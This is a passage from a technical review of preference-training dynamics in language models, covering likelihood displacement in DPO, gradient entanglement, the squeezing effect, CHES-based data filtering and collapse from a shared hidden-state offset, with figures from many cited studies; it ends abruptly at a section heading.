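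$$\Delta \ell_\theta(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \ell_\theta(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the same changes to the weights would raise both responses. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap always widens or stays the same. But the chosen response rises only if the inner product is below $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response falls only if it is below $\|g_l\|^2$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. Some invented numbers show the possible outcomes, with changes in units of $C$:

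| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

When both responses become more likely, as in the last row, that is a problem if the purpose of training was to stop the model from producing the rejected one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that both log-probabilities ended higher in one run and lower in another on held-out examples from TL;DR, a summarization dataset. They also report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes both log-probabilities more likely to fall together.

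The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is part of $C$, so it scales both changes equally. It determines how far a step moves the probabilities of the two responses, but not in which direction. If the chosen response's probability is falling, the shrinking weight slows the fall without reversing it.

One remedy is to weaken the rejected half of the gradient. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1. In the middle row of the table, a factor of 0.7 would make the chosen response's change +0.5 instead of −1, but the gap would grow by 1.8 instead of 3. Yang and colleagues prove that one step involves this trade-off whenever the inner product is positive but smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. They recommend a factor close to 1 and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and in direct comparisons of answers.

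Yang and colleagues also measured the overlap on UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so the rejected half of the gradient usually lowers the chosen response's probability. That probability falls overall only if the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. In 81.7% of the pairs, the inner product was smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$, so a step on such a pair alone would lower the rejected response's probability. In most of the rest, the step would raise it. Some of the overlap comes from poor data. In one pair they quote, both responses are the single word "Female."

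### Two tokens in one context

In the simplest case, the chosen response can't fall. Suppose both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, and training can change every token's score (its *logit*, $z$) independently. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and a token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalizing term that is the same for every token. That term cancels in the difference:

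$$\log p_w - \log p_l = z_w - z_l$$

A gradient step therefore raises the chosen token's logit by some amount $s$, lowers the rejected token's logit by $s$ and leaves the others alone. For small $s$, the chosen token's log-probability changes by

$$\Delta \log p_w \approx s\,(1 - p_w + p_l)$$

which is always positive. The probabilities of all the other tokens change by one common factor, so none of them gains on another.

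The chosen response's probability can fall only if the two responses' tokens are predicted from different contexts or share parameters. Both are true of real language models. Once two responses diverge, each continues from its own text, and the normalizing terms in their log-probabilities no longer cancel. A language model also computes each logit as the inner product of a vector for the token (its *unembedding*) and a hidden state that summarizes the text so far, so changing the hidden state changes all the logits at once.

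Razin and colleagues showed that shared parameters alone are enough. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and the answers were one token long. After a pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives averages for some of the token pairs at the point of the largest drop.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
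|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

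The fourth row shows the largest drop but the least harm, because the model still answers yes, with different capitalization or a leading space. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The catastrophic cases all involve two tokens with similar meanings.

As a simplified example, suppose the unembeddings are single numbers, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To raise "No" relative to "Never", the gradient moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, which is $-1-(-2)=+1$. A one-unit move lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. If training changes the unembeddings too, the chosen token also gets the direct boost from the independent-logit case, and the result depends on which effect is larger.

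Razin and colleagues prove a general version for real unembedding vectors $W$. The chosen token's log-probability is pushed down more strongly when this quantity is larger:

$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z\neq w,l} p_z\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

The first term measures the similarity of the two tokens. The second measures how closely other probable tokens align with the direction in which the hidden state moves. Shared parameters can also produce a common-mode offset, which shifts the final hidden states of both responses in the same way and barely changes a ranking loss.

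### Similar responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the hidden states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. The derivation treats the hidden states as directly trainable and sets several coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in practice.

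The score depends heavily on length, since hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. In the extreme case where every hidden state is the same unit vector, a chosen response of 60 tokens and a rejected one of 40 would score $60\times40-60^2=-1{,}200$. With the lengths swapped, the score would be +800. Displacement therefore tends to increase when the rejected response is longer.

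To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained models with DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Neither the edit distance between the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the fall.

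They then measured the harm in a case where good and bad outcomes are easy to tell apart. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, labelled refusals as better, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. The share of training prompts that the models refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, although the training aimed only to make them refuse. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other.

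Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better and raised the refusal rates. Most of the kept pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer.

This is strong evidence that displacement can do serious damage, but the harmful pairs were not easy ones. The label gap is narrower between two refusals than between a refusal and a compliant answer, so the filter kept the clear-cut pairs. This is consistent with the selection experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues.

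### The squeezing effect

A different mechanism does involve easy pairs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examine what happens when the rejected token gets a downward push without a chosen token in the same context to balance it. With independent logits, pushing down token $l$ with step size $s$ gives

$$z_l \leftarrow z_l - s\,(1-p_l), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

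The logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them rises the most. The next table shows the result of one step with $s=1$ for two four-token vocabularies.

| Token | Pushing down an unlikely token | Pushing down a likely token |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected token | 0.001 → 0.0002 | 0.50 → 0.32 |
| Most likely other token | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.30 → 0.43 |
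| Second other token | 0.10 → 0.055 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| Third other token | 0.099 → 0.055 | 0.05 → 0.056 |

In the second column of results, the rejected token loses a good deal of probability and all the others gain. In the first column, the rejected token starts with a probability of only 0.001, yet the most likely token gains 0.09. Nearly all of that gain comes from the two middle tokens, whose probability falls by almost half even though the loss has no term for them. This shift of probability from other tokens to the most likely one is called the *squeezing effect*.

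For small steps, the update gives a simple rule for which tokens gain:

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\Big(p_i + p_l - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the distribution are the same, so it is large when the distribution is peaked. In the first example it is 0.66, and a token with a probability of 0.10 is far below the level at which it would gain. In the second example it is 0.365. The rejected token's probability of 0.50 exceeds that, so every other token gains.

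Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always falls and the most likely other token always rises. They describe the rest as trends, namely that squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected token is less likely. They acknowledge that the cancellation in a shared context still applies. If the token with probability 0.10 in the first example had been the chosen token in the same context, the combined step would have raised it to 0.23 and lowered the most likely token to 0.68.

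They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During DPO they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and scrambled text. All eventually became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position of the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight passes over the data, a faster rise than supervised fine-tuning had produced for the chosen responses themselves.

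That result shows the distributions became more peaked, as squeezing predicts. It doesn't show which response gained probability, because the most likely tokens at successive positions may not form a sentence. Eight passes is also much more training than the single pass common in practice. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the peaking explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

Their remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This seems perverse, but it raises the rejected responses out of the low-probability region where squeezing is strongest. On Qwen1.5-1.8B with HH-RLHF prompts, they compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained in the usual way:

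| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, and its total for the most likely tokens rose less. This supports the mechanism fairly directly, although the two judges disagree about the size of the gain and the comparison involves one small model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also pushes down poor responses.

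Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, explain squeezing through the curvature of the loss. They track the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, which a push-down step enlarges fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. In a three-class example, they trained a classifier towards class 0 and then pushed down the probability of class 1. The probability of class 2 also fell, and only that of class 0 rose.

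Their remedy computes each gradient at slightly shifted output-layer weights, which counteracts growth in the high-curvature directions. On GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, training this way raised the probability of the chosen responses, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. The squeezing effect is only one possible cause of likelihood displacement, although Luo and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. The displacement in the refusal experiment seems to have a different cause, because the models had written both answers themselves and so the rejected answers were not especially unlikely.

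### Unlikely responses at full weight

Squeezing is strongest for rejected tokens that the model would hardly ever produce. The policy usually ranks pairs with such tokens correctly already, but every pair starts DPO with a weight of 0.5, however improbable the rejected response is under the reference model. Pairs that are already separated, in the sense that the policy ranks them correctly, can therefore do harm under DPO.

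In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain unstable training in models that handle both images and text mainly through this type of pair. They call rejected responses with almost no probability "easy negatives" and argue that these contribute a disproportionate share of the gradient while teaching the model little. They accept that DPO's shrinking weight protects against the most extreme cases, but consider it insufficient for moderately easy ones, where $\sigma(m)$ is between about 0.8 and 0.99, especially at high $\beta$.

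That claim is only partly right. At $\sigma(m)=0.8$ the weight is 0.20, or 40% of its starting value, so the push is still considerable. At 0.99 the weight is 0.01, or 2% of its starting value, and one untrained pair has as much weight as 50 such pairs. A high $\beta$ makes the push stronger at first but also makes it fade sooner. When the gap has widened by 2 nats, $\beta$ times the weight is 0.13 for $\beta=0.5$ and 0.045 for $\beta=0.1$. At 20 nats it is 0.00002 for $\beta=0.5$ and 0.012 for $\beta=0.1$, so the lower $\beta$ now gives the stronger push.

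DPO's protection has a greater weakness earlier in training. In the single-pair model used earlier for the growth of the margin, the total push a pair has received is proportional to its margin. The pair therefore receives half of the push needed to reach a margin of 5 by the time its margin is 2.5, which takes only 9% of the training time needed to reach 5. The shrinking weight delays the second half of the push but not the first, however unlikely the rejected response was to begin with.

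Zhang and colleagues add a "cooling weight" that depends on the policy's own probabilities. If $\bar\ell$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, the weight is

$$w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

and it multiplies the rejected response's half of the reward margin. With a floor of −2 nats and $\tau=0.5$, for example, a rejected response that averages −1 nat per token keeps 88% of its effect and one that averages −4 keeps 2%. The chosen response still gets its upward push, so on a very easy pair the method comes close to supervised training on the chosen response.

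The average log-probability per token is only a rough guide to squeezing, though, because the effect depends on individual tokens. A rejected response with 99 tokens at a probability of 0.5 and one at 0.001 averages −0.76 nats, so the cooling weight would hardly reduce the push on its one very unlikely token. Total log-probability is an even worse guide, because it can be very low even when no single token is very unlikely. A 100-token response totals about −100 nats if each token has a probability of 0.37.

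The method, CW-DPO, did well with Qwen2.5-VL, a model of 72 billion parameters. These are averages over five runs:

| Test | Before | Supervised | DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO image captions (CIDEr score) | 128.8 | 136.5 | 136.9 | 142.6 |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 70.2 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.6 |
| MMBench (mixed visual skills) | 84.9 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 89.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the cooling weight was the main source of the gains. The full method also uses rejected responses generated by the model itself and a modified supervised stage. The supervised stage is meant to keep rejected responses from becoming too improbable, but its formula penalizes the model when they are too probable. DPO scored no lower than the starting model on any of these tests, so the results are better evidence that the method improves on DPO than that it repairs damage.

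### Where the rejected responses come from

If unlikely rejected responses cause the harm, then taking rejected responses from another model should make results worse. *3D-Properties* tests this prediction as part of a broader account of DPO's problems: the rejected response's probability falls much faster than the chosen one's rises, DPO gradually reduces to suppressing rejected responses, and probability spreads to responses outside the data.

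The first two claims rely on gradients with respect to probabilities, which training does not adjust directly. The gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are equal and opposite at every margin.

A toy model illustrates the third claim, using a small neural network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Two of the ten never appear in the preference data. Under DPO, the chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. *3D-Properties* describes this dispersal as random, whereas in Ren and Sutherland's analysis the probability goes to whichever response is already most probable. The toy result doesn't show which account is right, because the other eight responses all eventually lost probability and only the two unseen ones could gain it.

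The more informative experiment used two Baichuan2 models and problems from the MATH dataset. The chosen solution came from either the model itself or the dataset, and the rejected solution came from either the model or Qwen1.5-7B. Each score is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two mathematics tests.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
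|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13-billion-parameter model's results fit the prediction well. Using Qwen's rejected solutions lowered its score by 6 to 9 points and left it below where it started. With the larger model, using Qwen's rejected solutions lowered the score by 3 points when the chosen solutions were the model's own, but raised it by 2.4 points when the chosen solutions came from the dataset.

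Cai and colleagues' programming results also show that rejected responses from another source are not reliably harmful. Their student model did better with rejected programs from a much smaller model than with its own. The squeezing effect depends on how many very unlikely tokens the rejected responses contain, which neither experiment measured.

### Whether the fall matters

Some fall in the chosen response's probability is expected, because "chosen" only means better than one alternative. Suppose the reference model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to an excellent, a decent and a poor response, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At $\beta=1$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives them 0.50, 0.37 and 0.13. If the dataset contains only the pair of decent and poor responses, the decent response is the chosen one, and its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.37 even under perfect training.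 This fall is desirable because the excellent response gains probability.

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses also makes a later fall in their probability less worrying, because it raises the probability of those exact wordings well above that of other good answers. Razin and colleagues say that displacement may often be benign in general chat training, given how often DPO improves models there. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues limit their concern similarly. It is unclear which way either response's probability should move if both are samples from a model still in training, but a chosen response that is a correct proof, a working program or an answer from a much stronger model should become more likely, or at least not less.

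This reply weakens any argument that treats a fall in the chosen response's probability as damage in itself. DPO-Positive, for instance, adds a penalty whenever that probability drops below its value under the reference model, so it penalizes harmless falls as well as harmful ones. But the reply doesn't show that the probability moves to good responses. The loss doesn't specify where it goes, and in the refusal experiment much of it went to compliance with unsafe requests.

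*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the idea that pushing down rejected responses is mostly destructive. Wang and colleagues measured the effects of the two halves of DPO's gradient separately. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and collected the final model's answers to held-out prompts. Then they calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether a step on each half of the loss would have made those answers more or less likely.

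On prompts from the same dataset, the upward push on chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the downward push on rejected responses had no clear tendency to move it in that direction. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the upward push moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the downward push moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

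Wang and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from the squeezing produced by a single push-down step to a whole run of DPO can be misleading. When they trained a model only to suppress certain responses, the downward push steadily shaped the final answers, as the single-step analysis suggests. In DPO, the upward push on chosen responses changes the outcome. But their method doesn't rule out squeezing on the training prompts, because it measures movement towards the final answers on new prompts, not how peaked the distributions become.

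They also removed the downward push early in training, when it was working against the final answers, and in a separate run removed the upward push later on. Both changes lowered the win rate, so each push seems to restrain the other usefully. *3D-Properties* reports that weakening the push on rejected responses, by giving them a smaller $\beta$ than chosen ones, helped its models write poems to a set form. But with the chosen response's $\beta$ at 0.1, scores got worse again when the rejected response's $\beta$ fell below about 0.08.

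## Better ranking with worse text

If preference training harms a model by overfitting to quirks of its training pairs, the model should rank held-out pairs from the same source less accurately than it did at an earlier checkpoint. Held-out loss is a weaker test because wider margins alone can raise it. In several experiments, these measures and the quality of the text the model writes often moved in opposite directions.

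### Win rates that peak and then fall

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during a single pass of DPO on Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Both rose at first. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The text got worse even though the prompts came from the training data. The ranking analysis covers only training pairs, but the loss on test pairs was still falling when the win rate began to drop, which is evidence against overfitting.

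In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference model's log-probability gap in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 2, which changes which pairs get the most weight in the gradient. For example, in ordinary DPO ($\gamma=1$) with $\beta=0.1$, a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by 20 nats and one that it misranks by 20 both start with a weight of 0.5. At $\gamma=0$ the correctly ranked pair starts with 0.12 and the misranked one with 0.88, and at $\gamma=2$ these weights are reversed. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together at larger values of $\gamma$, and they diverged in models whose parameters had moved far from their starting values. If the harm came mainly from pushing correctly ranked pairs, a small $\gamma$ should have been safer, so the distance a model moves seems to matter more than which pairs get the most weight at the start.

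Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with three losses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's. As a policy moved away from its reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. When only weakly constrained to stay near the reference model, most of the largest models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Each pair appears only once in the first pass, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline.

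The win rates followed a curve that researchers had earlier fitted to classical RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the quality of the text, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and at 2.7 times that distance the gain is gone. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact form isn't important. Small models declined soonest. IPO declined less than DPO, and hardly at all with the largest model, which suggests that a finite target helps. But SLiC's hinge loss also stops increasing the margin once it reaches a fixed value, and SLiC performed much like DPO.

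Rafailov and colleagues also measured reward accuracy on held-out data and found that it had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

Their explanation is that a preference loss leaves too much undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one label ranking the first above the second and another ranking the second above the first. If the reference model gives these two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. This is true if each has 50%, but also if each has almost none and the third response has the rest. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. This is a version of the argument about where probability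 moves, and it would apply even if the model ranked every held-out pair correctly.

Weak ties to the reference model remain a problem for later methods. In a summarization experiment with three random seeds, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that all but one of the earlier methods it compared still over-optimized at $\beta=0.01$. A developer who chooses settings by held-out accuracy may well choose this value. Najafi and Fyshe (2025) tuned models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, and reward accuracy on the validation pairs was consistently highest at $\beta=0.01$, the smallest value they considered.

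*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also reports that, among policies trained on a fixed dataset, how accurately a policy classified preference pairs had little correlation with how often its answers won. Those pairs came from the training split, however, so the result can't show whether the ranking ability carried over to new pairs.

### Perfect training accuracy without harm

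A model can also overfit by some measures and still write better text. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral-7B with supervised learning, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback at $\beta=0.1$. After one pass of DPO, the model's accuracy on the training pairs was perfect, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. To their surprise, this did not hurt its performance on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval. Their best model, trained with three passes of DPO, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.00 for a model trained with one pass.

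The released model's card on Hugging Face reports a held-out reward accuracy of 78%, an average reward margin of 3.8 and a loss of 0.75. The loss is above the 0.69 at which DPO starts, so by this measure three passes of training left the model worse at predicting held-out labels than giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Confident mistakes can explain this. If the misordered 22% of pairs accounted for all of the loss, their average loss would be 3.4.

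The held-out loss can therefore get worse while chat quality improves. The reverse happened in the single pass that Chen and colleagues followed. The *Zephyr* result depends on the starting point, because longer DPO training made the model worse when supervised fine-tuning had run for more than one pass. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval also test chat, so they could miss a decline in knowledge or reasoning skill.

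### A shift shared by both responses

*ECHO*, the study by Li and colleagues that introduced the idea of a loss's demand, gives the most extreme case of good ranking and bad text. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ordered by the severity of their physical consequences. Their loss compares the best response with the three below it, the second with the two below it, and the third with the last. With only two responses per list, this per-token loss is SimPO without the target margin.

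After three passes, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. When it generated text, it repeated the token "textt" in nearly every sample.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues looked at the final hidden states, from which the model computes its logits. At every position $t$ of the rejected responses, they subtracted the original model's hidden state from the trained model's and split the difference into two parts:

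$$\Delta h_t = \bar b + r_t$$

The vector $\bar b$, called the *common-mode offset*, is the average difference over all positions and responses, and $r_t$ is the part specific to one position. The offset pointed in nearly the same direction for different prompts, and for chosen and rejected responses the cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.996, where 1 means an identical direction.

Such an offset can ruin the text a model generates while barely changing a ranking loss. In this invented example, a rare token has a probability of one in a billion at every position, the most likely token has a probability of 50%, and the offset raises only the rare token's logit.

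| Rise in the rare token's logit | Its new probability | Change in every other token's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.002% | −0.00002 |
| 20 nats | 33% | −0.4 |
| 30 nats | 99.99% | −9.3 |

In the last row, the model almost always writes the rare token. Each token of the chosen and rejected responses has lost 9.3 nats, so both averages have fallen by 9.3. The gap between them is unchanged, and so is any loss that depends only on the gap.

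Real offsets come close to this. In four runs that collapsed, Li and colleagues added the trained offset to the original model's hidden states and rescored held-out responses. The scores of chosen and rejected responses fell by 15 to 65 nats per token, but the gap between them typically changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

In the fully trained model, though, the offset contributes more to the gap. When Li and colleagues subtracted it from the collapsed driving model, the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank from 52 to 20 nats per token. The position-specific changes probably explain this. The offset alone lowers the chosen responses by 65 nats per token, but training as a whole lowered them by only 21, so those changes must counteract much of the offset's effect on the chosen responses. A growing offset may therefore reduce the loss more than the first measurement suggests.

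The collapse also differs from the squeezing effect, in which the most likely token gains probability. Here, the tokens that came to dominate typically started with log-probabilities 17 to 39 nats below those of the original model's most likely tokens.

### Adding, hiding and removing the offset

A shared shift could be a by-product of collapse instead of its cause. Li and colleagues tested this by manipulating the offset directly.

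The researchers first added the offset to the final hidden states of the untrained Llama-2 model as it generated text. The token that had come to dominate during training then dominated the output for every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. When the researchers removed the part of the offset that pointed at this token, a different token dominated instead, so the problem lies in the whole direction rather than in a single token.

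They then trained with the offset subtracted from the hidden states used to score the rejected responses, so moving it towards a rare token no longer lowered those scores. On the driving data, the offset still grew to most of its usual length, but it no longer pointed at particular tokens and the model didn't collapse.

Finally, they removed the offset from the collapsed model at generation time. Subtracting half of its effect on the logits reduced the share of degenerate outputs on 60 held-out prompts from 100% to 0%. The model then wrote ordinary text but didn't use the required answer format, which it had never learned. Lowering only the logit of "textt" left 22% of outputs degenerate.

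These tests are strong evidence that the offset causes this kind of collapse. They also show that a model can rank well without collapsing. Four base models were trained at or beyond the point of collapse with penalties on the offset's length or its effect on the vocabulary, plus a supervised loss on the best response. No token took over, and the models still ordered 94% to 96% of held-out pairs correctly.

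Supervised fine-tuning on the best driving responses also produced a sizeable offset, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4 nats. The preference loss seems to determine how far the offset grows and which tokens it raises most.

### When one token takes over

Li and colleagues repeated the driving experiment on 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed. In 12 of those, a single token dominated the output. The other two repeated forms of one word, "collision" in Qwen2.5-14B and "crash" in Gemma-2-9B. Six models collapsed within three passes over the data, but five collapsed only in runs of 18 passes, far more than preference training normally uses.

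Whether a candidate token can overtake the original model's top token depends on the top token's initial lead and on how much the offset raises the candidate relative to it. The *dose* is this relative increase divided by the initial lead. In the invented example above, the top token leads the rare token by 20 nats, so the three rows have doses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

If the offset were the only change to the model, a dose above 1 would always make the candidate the top-ranked token. Training also makes position-specific changes, so the threshold has to be tested on the trained model. In 510 checkpoints from ten collapsing models, the token was never top-ranked at a majority of rejected positions while the median dose was below 1. Once it began to spread, it usually went from being top-ranked at under 10% of positions to a majority within 100 to 300 steps.

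However, a dose above 1 doesn't always cause collapse. Llama-3.2-3B reached a dose of 2.75 for the ordinary token "e", but the token ranked first at only 29% of positions, and the model's text stayed nearly as fluent as before. The other two models that didn't collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, had at most nine passes of training.

The tokens that took over on the driving data were mostly rare ones with unusually large output vectors, because the same offset raises such tokens the most. But on UltraFeedback, Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf".

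### Losses with different demands

Li and colleagues trained models with several losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs to see how collapse relates to a loss's demand, which is the gap per token at which the loss nearly stops pushing. The next table gives results after three and nine passes. "Pairs in order" is ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. The original Llama-2-7B scored 60% and the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 62%. Degenerate samples are repetitive or nearly empty. The last column shows how often a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

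| Loss and starting model | Demand, nats per token | Passes | Pairs in order | Degenerate samples | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 3 | 63% | 3% | 68% |
| | | 9 | 64% | 1% | 66% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 3 | 70% | 0.7% | 10% |
| | | 9 | 76% | 80% | 7% |
| Per-token loss with a reference model, Llama-2-7B | 42 | 3 | 68% | 99% | 26% |
| | | 9 | 71% | 99% | 17% |
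| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 3 | 67% | 1.3% | 63% |
| | | 9 | 75% | 0% | 34% |

With DPO at its usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the model did not degrade over nine passes, and its dose never exceeded 0.12. A model trained with SimPO from the same base produced poor text after three passes and had collapsed by nine, when its dose had reached 1.29. A model trained with the per-token loss collapsed within three passes. Adding a reference model to that loss made no real difference, so the reference model is probably not what keeps DPO from collapsing.

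This pattern supports the view that training too hard on pairs the model already separates is harmful. When the chosen response leads by 5 nats per token, the per-token loss still gives the pair 71% of the weight it would have with no lead. On the driving data, held-out accuracy levelled off after 300 to 500 steps, but the margin kept growing to three or four times its value at that point. Most of that growth came from pairs already in the right order and barely improved ranking.

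The same results are evidence against overfitting. Held-out ranking accuracy ended above its starting value in every row of the table, and for every loss it was higher after nine passes than after three. The models got better at ranking new pairs while their text got worse, which is better described as "over-optimization".

Demand isn't the only factor, though. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, which gives a demand of about 92 nats per token, and the dose never passed 1. High demand led to collapse only when the loss averaged log-probabilities over tokens. Their per-token loss with $\beta=10$ degraded the model's text even though its demand was only 0.5, close to DPO's. Averaging over tokens therefore seems risky in itself.

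The comparison between DPO and SimPO is also uneven. In the table, the SimPO runs that started from Llama-2 updated all the model's weights, while the DPO runs trained only a small adapter. With an adapter, SimPO's dose stayed at 0.53 after nine passes, and 28% of its samples were degenerate. Full training with DPO had not damaged the model after three passes, but there is no nine-pass result to compare with SimPO's.

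### Damage without collapse

After three passes of SimPO training starting from Llama-2, repetition tests flagged hardly any samples as degenerate, but the reward model scored the original model's answers higher on 90% of prompts. The trained model wrote strings of unrelated words, which those tests don't detect. Its probability had spread thinly across the vocabulary instead of concentrating on one token. Adding SimPO's offset to the original model didn't reproduce this, so the offset can't be the whole cause.

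Experiments with controlling the offset also suggest that keeping the probability of good responses from falling mattered more for ordinary text quality than the offset did. On UltraFeedback, the reward model preferred the untreated model's answers on 25% of prompts, compared with 20% when the offset was hidden from the per-token loss. Combining offset control with a supervised loss on the chosen responses raised this to 65%, but the supervised loss alone reached 64%.

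### Held-out ranking against an outside judge

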